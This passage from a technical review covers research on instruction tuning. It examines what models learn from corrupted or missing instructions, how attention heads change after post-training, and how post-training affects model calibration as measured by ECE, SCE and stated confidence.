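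In the other experiment, each training prompt kept the definition, but its solved example had a wrong answer of the right form. When tested with correct examples, the model did about as well as a normally trained one if training used no more than 50 examples per task. With 200 per task, the normally trained model was slightly better. Wrong examples in the test prompts lowered the scores, especially on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?". The model was therefore using the examples in the test, although it had not needed correct ones in training.

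To see where the improvement came from, Kung and Peng compared the tuned model with random guessing among the valid labels of each classification task:

| | Answers that are valid labels | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| T5 before tuning | 27% | 12.78% |
| T5 tuned on one example per task | 97% | 43% |
| Random guessing among valid labels | 100% | 42.6% |

The share of correct answers more than tripled, but only to the level of guessing. Accuracy among valid answers (the second column divided by the first) was about 47% before tuning and 44% after. From the first few examples, the model learned to answer with a valid label but not to choose the correct one more reliably.

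Kung and Peng conclude that much of the gain from instruction tuning may come from superficial patterns such as the answer format. This is convincing for very small amounts of training. But with 200 examples per task, the model reached 52%, well above guessing. LLaMA 7B scored 59.2% on classification when trained with full definitions and 56.6% when trained with shortened ones, so even with shortened definitions it had learned far more than the format.

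The experiments also never removed all the information about the task. The T5 prompts with shortened definitions still contained two correct examples, and those with wrong examples still had the full definition, so a model could work out the task from whichever part was intact. The results show that definitions and examples are largely interchangeable, but they don't show that the model does not use instructions.

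Badly formatted answers can also make a model score below its ability. T0 chose the right label 34.03% of the time on these tasks, less often than random guessing would, but about a third of its answers were not valid labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to valid labels, its score rose to 51.31%, while Tk-Instruct's rose only from 44.29% to 47.12%. T0 therefore did poorly in Wang and colleagues' comparison partly because of how it formatted its answers.

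The definition mattered more for Alpaca, which had been trained on varied requests instead of this collection. Without the full definition, its score on tasks with free-form answers fell from 44.4 to 34.8, while its classification score fell by only 3.4 points. Much of what a model needs to know about a classification task is in the list of labels, which free-form tasks lack. Kung and Peng trained no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and larger models may make more use of the definitions.

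### Scrambled instructions

Some evidence from larger models supports the idea that instructions can be corrupted without much harm. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 123,000 examples. They varied the share of examples with corrupted instructions from none to all. To corrupt an instruction, they shuffled, deleted, replaced, inserted or misspelled words, usually a quarter of the total.

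Training on corrupted instructions sometimes helped. Llama 70B scored 78.6% on MMLU after training only on corrupted instructions and 78.1% after training on clean ones. When the test instructions were corrupted, the scores were 72.8% and 71.4%. Other models gained less, and some did slightly better with clean training data. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that the corruption stops a model from depending on exact wording.

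In a more extreme test, Llama 8B was trained with every word of every instruction shuffled. It scored 62.3% on BIG-Bench Hard and 58.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 60.9% and 56.0% when trained on clean instructions. Both differences are about as large as the reported standard deviations, so they are better evidence that shuffling did no harm than that it helped.

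Two details of the experiment limit what can be concluded from this. A shuffled instruction still contains words such as "rewrite", "paragraph" and "shorter", and the input text was unchanged, so the task is often easy to guess. The test prompts also included solved examples, which left less for tuning to add. The untuned Llama 8B scored 65.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, higher than any of the tuned versions in this comparison.

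The results for corrupted GSM8K instructions look unreliable. Untuned Qwen 7B scored 79.9% on the clean test, 12.5% with a quarter of the instructions corrupted and 42.7% with all of them corrupted. Corrupting more instructions should not raise the score this much, so the scoring may have counted the clean questions in the mixed tests as wrong.

### Replacing labels with arbitrary symbols

Symbol tuning removes the instructions for a different purpose, to make a model learn from the solved examples in its prompt. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, pointed out that a model often doesn't need these examples in an ordinary training prompt. For instance, a model told to classify a sentence's sentiment as "positive" or "negative" can answer correctly without them. The researchers therefore removed the instruction and replaced the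 labels with unrelated symbols, such as "foo" and "bar", so that the model could learn what each label meant only from the examples.

They used 22 classification datasets and about 30,000 symbols to train Flan-PaLM, which had already been through instruction tuning. They then tested it on 11 other datasets with new symbols. Random guessing would give 42.4%, and the average accuracies before and after symbol tuning were:

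| The prompt contains | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and meaningful labels | 63.9 → 57.6 | 74.3 → 75.5 | 82.2 → 84.4 |
| Meaningful labels only | 61.6 → 54.3 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 77.4 → 78.8 |
| Instruction only | 42.4 → 58.2 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 |
| Neither | 44.2 → 52.8 | 50.5 → 60.3 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

Before symbol tuning, the smallest model did no better than chance when given an instruction and solved examples with arbitrary labels. T0 had similar trouble with "cat" and "dog". Symbol tuning helped every model in this setting, but it made the smallest one worse when the labels were meaningful, perhaps because that model now made less use of their ordinary meaning.

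The researchers also swapped the labels in the prompt's examples, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. Base models could follow the swap to some extent, but instruction tuning had made them much worse at it. Symbol tuning raised accuracy by 26.5 to 34.0 points, although the average was still not significantly above chance. Instruction tuning had thus made the models rely more on what a label usually means and less on its meaning in the examples.

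### Training on answers alone

The strongest evidence that a model needs little instruction data comes from Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They deleted every instruction from the 1,030 examples in LIMA and trained two base models on the answers alone. The loss is then $-\log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{empty prompt})$, so the training data do not pair answers with requests.

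They also trained the models on examples of a single kind, such as poems or chess games. AlpacaEval compared each model's answers to ordinary requests with those of the same base model tuned on LIMA in the normal way. A win rate of 50% would mean that the two were equally good:

| Training | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
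| Mathematics word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems still gave an ordinary explanation when asked how the US states got their names. Only the chess models kept producing what they had trained on.

Hewitt and colleagues explain the result by the links that a base model has already learned between requests and answers. They tested whether

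$$P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{instruction}) > P(\text{answer to another instruction} \mid \text{instruction})$$

Base Llama 2 gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to a different instruction in 80.4% of pairs, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Suppose a base model is given a request for a tiramisu recipe. It assigns the recipe ten times the probability of an unrelated poem, but assigns a still higher probability to another request for a recipe. Training that makes all answers more likely can make the recipe the most likely output without teaching the model that it fits the request.

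They then produced a similar effect without any training. They wrote three rules, which make the model more likely to stop as an answer gets longer, discourage repeated words and change the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. Combining the rules with the base model gives

$$P(w \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, P_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $w$ is the next token, $x$ the text so far and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Llama 2 7B with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons, ten times as many as without them. Removing any one rule lowered the figure to between 10% and 16%.

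Llama 2's pretraining may have included instruction data, which would make these results less surprising. But OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included any in its pretraining, gave similar results. The models trained on answers alone still lost more often than they won against models trained on both instructions and answers, so seeing the instructions helped.

This does not necessarily contradict the FLAN experiment, in which training on inputs and outputs alone brought no benefit. Wei and colleagues removed the request but left the input, so their model saw an English sentence followed by a translation in one example and by a different kind of answer in another, with no instruction to explain the difference. This could teach a model that the prompt does not determine the task. The tests also differ, since AlpacaEval rewards a helpful answer to a clear request, while FLAN's tests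 often require one particular label.

### Bringing out abilities or teaching the use of instructions

Researchers interpret these results in two ways. Some think instruction tuning mainly brings out abilities the base model already has. If so, a little data should be enough, the content of the training instructions should hardly matter, and the base model should perform about as well with a good prompt. Others think tuning teaches the model to use instructions. If so, removing or corrupting the training instructions should cause a lasting drop in performance, and a tuned model should respond differently to correct and incorrect instructions.

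Hewitt and colleagues' results clearly support the first view, because a model can't have learned to write recipes from training on poems, let alone from three rules. The finding by He and colleagues that 160 examples were enough for a large improvement clearly supports it too. Kung and Peng's comparison with guessing is also consistent with this view, because the earliest gains came from giving answers in the expected form.

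Other results are hard to explain this way. Training with instructions improved FLAN's base model about twice as much as training with dataset names did, and T0++ was more sensitive to wrong instructions than models trained on fewer datasets. Wei and colleagues also kept the model's weights fixed and optimised a sequence of ten vectors to serve as the prompt for each of eight tasks. With all the training data for each task, the base model averaged about 79% and FLAN about 87%, although FLAN had not been trained on related tasks. If instruction tuning only saved people from searching for a good prompt, optimising the prompt should have closed the gap. However, ten vectors may be too few to bring out everything the base model can do.

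The two views are compatible if they apply to different abilities. Answering a clear request seems to take very little training, because the base model already links requests with suitable answers. Using the details of an instruction takes training in which the right answer depends on them. In Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiment, a model trained on one fixed set of commands ignored new ones until the commands in its training prompts were varied. Similarly, symbol tuning made models use solved examples more by training them on tasks they could not answer without those examples.

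In most of the tests above, the task is easy to guess from the input, the labels or the examples, so they probably understate how much a model learns from instructions. A decisive test would train models with intact, scrambled or missing instructions, then give each model several different instructions for the same input, for example to translate, summarise or classify a review.

### What changes inside the model

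If tuning mainly brings out existing abilities, a tuned model should use much the same internal components as its base model. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared base and released instruct models of 3 to 4 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They gave each model a false statement, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", and checked whether it answered from the statement or from what it had learned in pretraining.

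The base models followed the false statement in 65% to 87% of cases, and the instruct models in only 22% to 37%. Pandere and colleagues then looked for the attention heads behind this choice. An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens, and a model has hundreds of them. They ranked the heads by how strongly each one pushed the model towards one answer or the other, and compared the top ten before and after post-training using the Jaccard index:

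$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The values were between 0.67 and 0.82, so eight or nine of the ten heads were the same. To test whether the heads mattered, the researchers suppressed the five that most favoured the prompt. The base models then followed false statements 31 to 83 points less often, while suppressing random heads had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that post-training changes how strongly existing heads act and does not build a new mechanism.

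*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt suggests a wrong answer. The base and instruct models shared seven of the ten most important attention heads in the early layers and nine of ten in the late layers. The early heads had more than twice as much effect in the instruct model as in the base model. Pandere and colleagues also cite earlier work on other tasks, in which fine-tuning strengthened the existing mechanism for tracking objects but changed the connections between components used in arithmetic.

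The results differ for individual neurons, which are much smaller units than heads. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compares the 200 most important neurons for each of three tasks, such as naming capitals, in two small models before and after post-training. Only 8% to 29% of these neurons were the same, although the top 200 remained concentrated in the same layers. This may still be consistent with the results for heads, because a model has far more neurons than heads. If many neurons do similar work, small changes can alter which ones rank in the top 200 without changing the overall mechanism.

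All three comparisons use released instruct models, so they can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training. They also mostly cover tasks the base model can already do, where some reuse of its components is expected.

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, compared the base, SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 2 to separate the stages of training. They recorded the model's internal state at the end of an instruction, such as a request for the antonym of an adjective, and inserted it into a run that contained only the adjective. This made the right answer more likely, even in the base model. A simple classifier also identified the task from the internal state with more than 98% accuracy, both before and after tuning. It may have relied partly on telltale words, since an instruction to give an antonym usually contains the word "antonym".

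Bigoulaeva and colleagues then traced which attention heads carried information from the instruction to the answer. They conclude that the base model already represents the task, and that tuning teaches it to use this representation to select the right processing in later layers. This would reconcile the two views, because the ability would come from pretraining and tuning would link it to the instruction. The evidence for this last step is weak, because the researchers traced the heads only in models with 1 billion parameters and did not test switching them off. The patterns after SFT and after DPO were broadly similar, which suggests that most of the observed change came from the supervised stage.

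## Calibration of released models before and after post-training

Most of the studies so far measured the accuracy of tuned models. The usual way to measure the effect of post-training on calibration is to ask a base model and the same developer's instruct version the same questions and compare their calibration. This requires no training and covers models that people use. In almost every such comparison, the probabilities a model gives its answers are less well calibrated after post-training. Results conflict for the confidence a model states in words. The ECE values below are in percentage points, so an ECE of 0.06 appears as 6.

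### Early observations

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided that the prompt listed the options with letters and the model answered with a letter. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt, but it still depended on the wording of the options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

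In a quick side experiment, the team tested versions of these models that had been through RLHF. Their calibration looked very poor. The researchers then applied temperature scaling, which makes probabilities less extreme. With a temperature $T$, the probability $p_i$ of option $i$ becomes

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Kadavath and colleagues used $T = 2.5$. At that temperature, a model that had given one option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each would instead give the first 0.68 and the others 0.11 each. This single value largely repaired calibration on three benchmarks. Temperature scaling never changes which option ranks first, so RLHF seems to have exaggerated the models' confidence without erasing the difference between their more and less confident answers. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting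 the temperature could not fix.

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) includes reliability diagrams for GPT-4 on part of MMLU, covering the probabilities of all four answer options. The base model was highly calibrated, and post-training harmed its calibration significantly. On a set of exams, the average score was 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after RLHF, so the model's ability had not declined. Many later papers cite these diagrams, although they cover only one model and one test. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) soon reported a similar decline for Llama 2 70B, whose base and chat versions outsiders could test.

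### Separating the chat template from the training

An instruct model has different weights from its base model, but people usually also prompt it differently, with a chat template. If a study changes both at once, it can't tell which one affects calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore tested six pairs of models on MMLU in three set-ups:

- the base model with a plain text prompt
- the instruct model with the same plain prompt
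- the instruct model with its chat template

The first two set-ups differ only in the weights, so the gap between them measures the effect of post-training. The last two use the same weights, so the gap between them measures the effect of the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct | Accuracy, instruct with template | ECE, base | ECE, instruct | ECE, instruct with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
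| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Average | 68.1% | 71.8% | 72.9% | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

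On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1. The template raised them by another 1.1 and 2.7 points. The average Brier score worsened at each step, from 0.153 to 0.217 and then 0.232. Since the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, the gain in accuracy did not make up for the loss of calibration.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that post-training is the main cause and the template a smaller one. That is true of the averages and of the Qwen and Gemma models, but not of the Llama models. For Llama 3.1 8B, training and template each added about 5 points, and for the 70B version the template added slightly more than training. The two prompts also differ a little in wording, so the markers may not account for all of the template's effect. An instruct model may also behave more like its base model without the template, in which case the plain prompt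 would understate the effect of training.

The test probably used only 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's subjects, because 15 of the 18 accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285. With that many questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2.7 points. A small sample also tends to inflate a low ECE, because the accuracy in a bin with few answers rarely matches the bin's average confidence exactly. Neither effect could produce an average rise of 13 points. The template's effect was much smaller, but it went in the same direction for all six models.

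Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say their Brier scores cover all four options, but some of the values are too high for that. If a model were always certain and right 58% of the time, its score would be about 0.21 over all four options and 0.42 over its chosen answers alone. The reported score for Gemma 3 4B with the template is 0.416. The scores therefore seem to cover only the chosen answer, at least for the instruct models. If so, Gemma 3 4B gave nearly all its answers a probability close to 1, whether they were right or wrong.

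### The same comparison in other languages

Developers tune their models mostly on a few widely used languages, so calibration might have suffered only in those. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* using GlobalMMLU, which has the same roughly 14,000 questions in 42 languages. They measured the probability a model assigned to each candidate answer and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1.

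The released instruct models were more overconfident than their base models in every language, including some that the tuning data are unlikely to contain. This suggests that post-training raises confidence beyond the topics and languages it covers. Results in 42 languages are weaker evidence than 42 separate experiments would be, because the same models answered translations of the same questions. If something about the questions makes a model overconfident in English, the Yoruba translations may well do the same.

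### Open questions and step-by-step reasoning

For open questions, no single token holds the whole answer, so Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence by agreement among samples. Their procedure for each question was as follows:

1. They put five solved examples in the prompt and sampled 50 answers.
2. They grouped answers with the same meaning. For mathematics, a program usually extracted the final result. For other questions, a second language model did the grouping, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer.
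3. They took the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the 50 samples as the confidence.

They ran more than 650 evaluations of this kind on models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or with step-by-step reasoning. The general pattern was:

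| Type of answer | Base models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| Word, phrase or sentence | Well calibrated | Often overconfident |
| Step by step, school mathematics (GSM8K) | Underconfident | Underconfident |
| Step by step, mostly competition mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2) | Underconfident | Overconfident |

The first row extends the multiple-choice results to open questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues found no link between a base model's accuracy and its calibration on these questions, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

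The underconfidence in the other rows comes partly from how the method defines confidence. Suppose 30 of 50 worked solutions to a problem give 18 and the other 20 give various wrong numbers. The confidence in 18 is then 0.60. If the most common answer is right for nearly every such problem, the model is underconfident, even though 40% of its individual solutions are wrong. The same base models were well calibrated on the same datasets when they answered immediately, so the mismatch came from the reasoning, not the mathematics. A base model is therefore not a well-calibrated standard in every setting. When both models reason before answering, the base model may even be underconfident and the instruct model overconfident.

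The results also show that a strong model can look better calibrated than a weak one because it has less room to be overconfident. A model that is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most 5 points on average, while one that is right 40% of the time can be overconfident by up to 60. Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error among overconfident models, apart from the effect of this limit. A low calibration error on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong.

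### How the measure changes the result

Not every comparison shows a decline. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared seven base models with their released versions on several multiple-choice tests, using two measures of error. One was ECE. The other, static calibration error (SCE), uses the probabilities of all the options and bins each option separately before averaging:

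$$\text{SCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{m,k}|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_{m,k}) - \text{conf}(B_{m,k})\big|$$

Here $K$ is the number of options and $B_{m,k}$ is the set of questions for which the probability of option $k$ falls in bin $m$. Separating the options matters because errors can cancel out in ECE. Suppose a model often answers A or D with a confidence of 0.70, and is right 60% of the time with A and 80% with D. If both answers are equally common, their combined accuracy is 70% and ECE shows no error, while SCE includes a gap of 10 points for each.

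ECE fell after post-training for OLMo 7B and Qwen 72B on HellaSwag, and for Llama 3 8B on the humanities part of MMLU. In these three cases, SCE rose or barely changed.

SCE also depended on how confidence was measured. The results above used the probability of each option's full text. This can be misleading when the options are nearly identical, as in an MMLU question whose options are all masses of $2.2 \times 10^{n}$ kg and differ only in the exponent. Oh and Hwang therefore also used the probability of only the least likely token in each option. With this method, SCE fell by about 1% to 6% of its original value for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. When they used the probabilities of the option letters, SCE rose for every model on every test.

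Oh and Hwang regard letters with SCE as the strictest combination and conclude that post-training consistently harms calibration by that standard. There are good reasons to prefer both letters and SCE, but Oh and Hwang chose them after seeing that other combinations gave mixed results. A study that chose its measures in advance would be more convincing.

The task may also affect the result. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tests whether models can tell what a user wants from a short message. Calibration was worse after post-training in five of the eight base and instruct pairs and better in three. ECE fell from 17.3 to 6.6 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 22.0 to 8.5 for the 3B version, but the instruct version of SmolLM2 1.7B had an ECE of 76.8, the worst of all 41 models in the study. The study approximated confidence from free text, so its results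 are weaker evidence than those based on the probabilities of option letters, but they suggest that the decline is not universal.

### Confidence stated in words

The disagreement is greatest when researchers ask a model how sure it is. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, measured both kinds of confidence in three pairs of models on ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU and CommonsenseQA. They took the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, then asked it in a second prompt for the probability that this answer was correct. Each cell in the table gives the base model's value first and the instruct model's second. The last column is calculated from the published averages, and a negative value means underconfidence.

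| Model and test | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence | Stated confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Easy | 6.9 → 11.3 | 35.3 → 22.8 | −31.0 → −21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 4.4 → 21.3 | 40.8 → 29.8 | −12.0 → −3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CommonsenseQA | 1.6 → 12.7 | 59.1 → 47.0 | −57.8 → −43.5 |
| Mistral 7B, ARC-Easy | 8.4 → 10.2 | 10.8 → 11.9 | −3.5 → +10.4 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 1.2 → 22.3 | 36.6 → 35.4 | +25.3 → +31.8 |
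| Mistral 7B, CommonsenseQA | 5.1 → 15.2 | 24.9 → 27.6 | −9.5 → +23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 8.0 → 8.5 | 33.0 → 8.5 | −33.0 → +8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.5 → 5.9 | 16.6 → 23.7 | −15.9 → +23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 7.7 → 11.5 | 24.0 → 15.9 | −24.0 → +15.2 |

After post-training, the calibration error of token probabilities rose in all nine comparisons, while that of stated confidence fell in six. On MMLU, the token-probability ECE of Qwen2.5 7B rose from 4.4 to 21.3, although the study of intent classification found that calibration improved for the same pair of models.

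The last column explains most of the conflict. Stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons, as expected from the other measures. But in eight of them the base model's stated confidence had been too low on average, so raising it could lower the ECE. On ARC-Easy, Llama 3.1 8B was right 82.2% of the time both before and after post-training. Its average stated confidence rose from 49%, far below its accuracy, to 90%, somewhat above it, which cut the ECE from 33.0 to 8.5. Adding about 40 points to every stated confidence would have lowered the ECE similarly. A fall in ECE therefore doesn't show that the instruct model's stated confidence is better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

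Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence was less well calibrated after post-training in all six of their model pairs. With the chat template, the post-trained models had an average ECE of 60.8 for confidence stated as a percentage, compared with 39.3 for the base models. For confidence stated in phrases, the averages were 50.1 for the post-trained models and 34.0 for the base models. ECE also rose from 9.6 to 28.8 for P(True), the probability that a model gives to the word "true" when asked whether an answer is true.

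However, they presented each of the four options in turn and asked how likely it was to be correct, rather than asking only about the answer the model had chosen. This makes a large difference for a model that tends to agree with whatever answer it is shown. If a model always states 90% confidence and its chosen answers are right 82% of the time, its ECE on those answers is 8. Over all four options, only a quarter of which are right, its ECE is 65. The models did have this tendency. When the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, which raises confidence further, the average confidences in the four options added up to between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method.

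Asking about the chosen answer tests whether a user can rely on the model's confidence in what it says, while asking about every option tests whether the model can also recognise a wrong answer when someone suggests one. Post-training could improve the first and harm the second. The studies also used mostly different models. In the one case they share, Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, both found that stated confidence became less well calibrated.

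Tian and colleagues are often cited on the other side of this dispute, because they found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. But they were comparing two measures within the same post-trained model. They asked five models short factual questions and estimated each model's probabilities by sampling ten answers per question. In a separate prompt, they asked for an answer together with a confidence. The ECE values for sampling and for stated confidence were:

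| Released model | TriviaQA, sampled / stated | SciQ, sampled / stated | TruthfulQA, sampled / stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.0 / 6.8 | 25.6 / 23.4 | 45.1 / 38.9 |
| GPT-4 | 7.8 / 2.4 | 21.9 / 20.1 | 44.5 / 35.0 |
| Claude 1 | 7.4 / 4.9 | 21.6 / 26.5 | 43.2 / 44.0 |
| Claude 2 | 8.9 / 7.2 | 18.1 / 20.4 | 40.9 / 34.5 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 15.1 / 7.1 | 26.6 / 19.6 | 40.5 / 38.6 |

Stated confidence had the lower error in 12 of 15 cases. The advantage grew when the prompt asked for several guesses with a probability for each. With four guesses, GPT-4's error on the science questions in SciQ fell to 5.6. The results for Llama 2 70B Chat were mixed. Stated confidence cut its ECE on TriviaQA by more than half but worsened its Brier score, so the stated numbers separated right from wrong answers less well.

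These results are compatible with a decline during post-training, because a model's stated confidence can be worse than it was in the base model and still be better than the instruct model's own probabilities. They are harder to reconcile with the results of Proskurina and colleagues, whose instruct models never had a lower error for stated confidence than for token probabilities. The prompt may partly explain the difference. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for its answer and then, in a second step, its confidence, as Proskurina and colleagues did, its error on SciQ rose from 23.4 to 34.0, which is worse than sampling. The models in the 2026 study were also much smaller than GPT-4, and the questions were multiple-choice.

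Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that RLHF tends to make models overstate their confidence in their answers. This fits the rise in stated confidence that Proskurina and colleagues found.

### Several stages of training in one comparison

Comparing a base model with its released version measures the combined effect of everything the developer did in between. If ECE rises by 13 points, the supervised stage could have caused all of the rise or none of it. One stage could also have raised ECE by 20 points and the next lowered it by 7.

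Many papers nevertheless name a cause. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration, and cites the GPT-4 report. OpenAI's diagrams compared GPT-4 only before and after all of post-training, so they can't show that instruction tuning and RLHF each do harm. Proskurina et al. and Sanz-Guerrero et al. likewise attribute what they measured in released instruct models to "instruction tuning".

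Differences between model families also don't show which stage of post-training damages calibration. With the plain prompt, ECE rose by 32 points for Gemma 3 4B and by only 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. In Oh and Hwang's tests with option letters, OLMo 7B had the largest relative increase in SCE on every test and Qwen2 72B the smallest. Oh and Hwang attribute this stable order mainly to the data and algorithms that each developer used in post-training. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size and pretraining, and the same absolute increase is a larger relative increase when the base model's error was small. To identify the stage responsible, researchers need a checkpoint from between the stages, such as the supervised-only version in a line of Mistral models that Nakkiran and colleagues also tested.

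## Training runs that isolate the stage at which calibration falls

Some researchers have trained their own models and measured calibration between stages, while others have used model families whose developers published a supervised-only version. Their results conflict. In one set of experiments, supervised instruction tuning worsened calibration and reinforcement learning did not worsen it further. In another, the model was still fairly well calibrated after supervised tuning, and DPO then made its calibration much worse. ECE values are again in percentage points.

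### Supervised tuning on its own

Zhu and colleagues started from LLaMA 7B, an early base model from Meta, and trained it for three epochs, or passes through the data. Some runs used the model-written Alpaca data. Others used OpenAssistant, from which the team took about 11,000 instructions and answers that volunteers had written. When comparing the two, they cut both to the same size. They measured the probability of the model's chosen token in three tests:

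- continuing ordinary text from a random point
- continuing a Wikipedia passage with the first token of a name, which tests factual memory
- answering MMLU questions with a letter, after five solved examples

Calibration generally got worse on all three, and in almost every run it kept getting worse with more training. Full training on Alpaca harmed calibration most. The OpenAssistant model did better, and after one epoch it was better calibrated on MMLU than LLaMA, but this advantage disappeared in later epochs. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, so calibration did not fall simply because the models lost ability.

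Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca harmed calibration more than OpenAssistant did because it is less varied. A program generated Alpaca's examples from only 175 seed tasks. When the team plotted the answers by meaning, Alpaca's formed tight clusters, while OpenAssistant's were more spread out. They acknowledge that this explanation rests mostly on intuition. The two datasets also differ in who wrote the answers, and no training run changed diversity while holding the rest fixed.

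The first two tests are also an odd way to measure an assistant's calibration. They count a token as correct only if it matches the original text, but a model just trained on chatbot answers may well assign a higher probability to a different continuation. The MMLU results are better evidence because each question has a correct answer.

The team repeated the runs with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to some of them. For a weight matrix $W$, the corrected matrix is

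$$W' = W + BA$$

up to a fixed scaling factor, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. A typical matrix in LLaMA 7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 8$, as in these runs, $B$ and $A$ together have about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. With LoRA, further epochs often raised the ECE by only around 0.1 points. However, the paper does not measure how well the models followed instructions. LoRA may have protected calibration, or it may just have changed the model less in every respect.

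For the last stage, Zhu and colleagues took the Alpaca model after three epochs and trained it further with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF. The reward model was trained on GPT-4's rankings of answers instead of people's. Three epochs of PPO did not significantly raise ECE. This shows only that PPO did no further harm, although the paper lists RLHF as helping to maintain calibration. The run also used LoRA, which had limited the damage in the supervised stage, and it started from a model that was already badly calibrated.

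Later supervised-only models also became overconfident. Databricks, a software company, made Dolly by training the Pythia base models on about 15,000 instructions and answers that its employees had written. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, asked Pythia and Dolly whether sentences from medical abstracts described a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship:

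| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 7B | 25.1% | 13.1 | 1.32 |
| Dolly 7B | 24.0% | 36.3 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 12B | 23.1% | 14.9 | 1.32 |
| Dolly 12B | 21.2% | 56.4 | 0.53 |

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability across the four options. It is 0 if one option gets all the probability and 1.39 if all four get the same amount. None of the models did better than guessing. The Pythia models spread their probability almost evenly, which is appropriate for a guess, while the Dolly models gave their guesses much higher probabilities.

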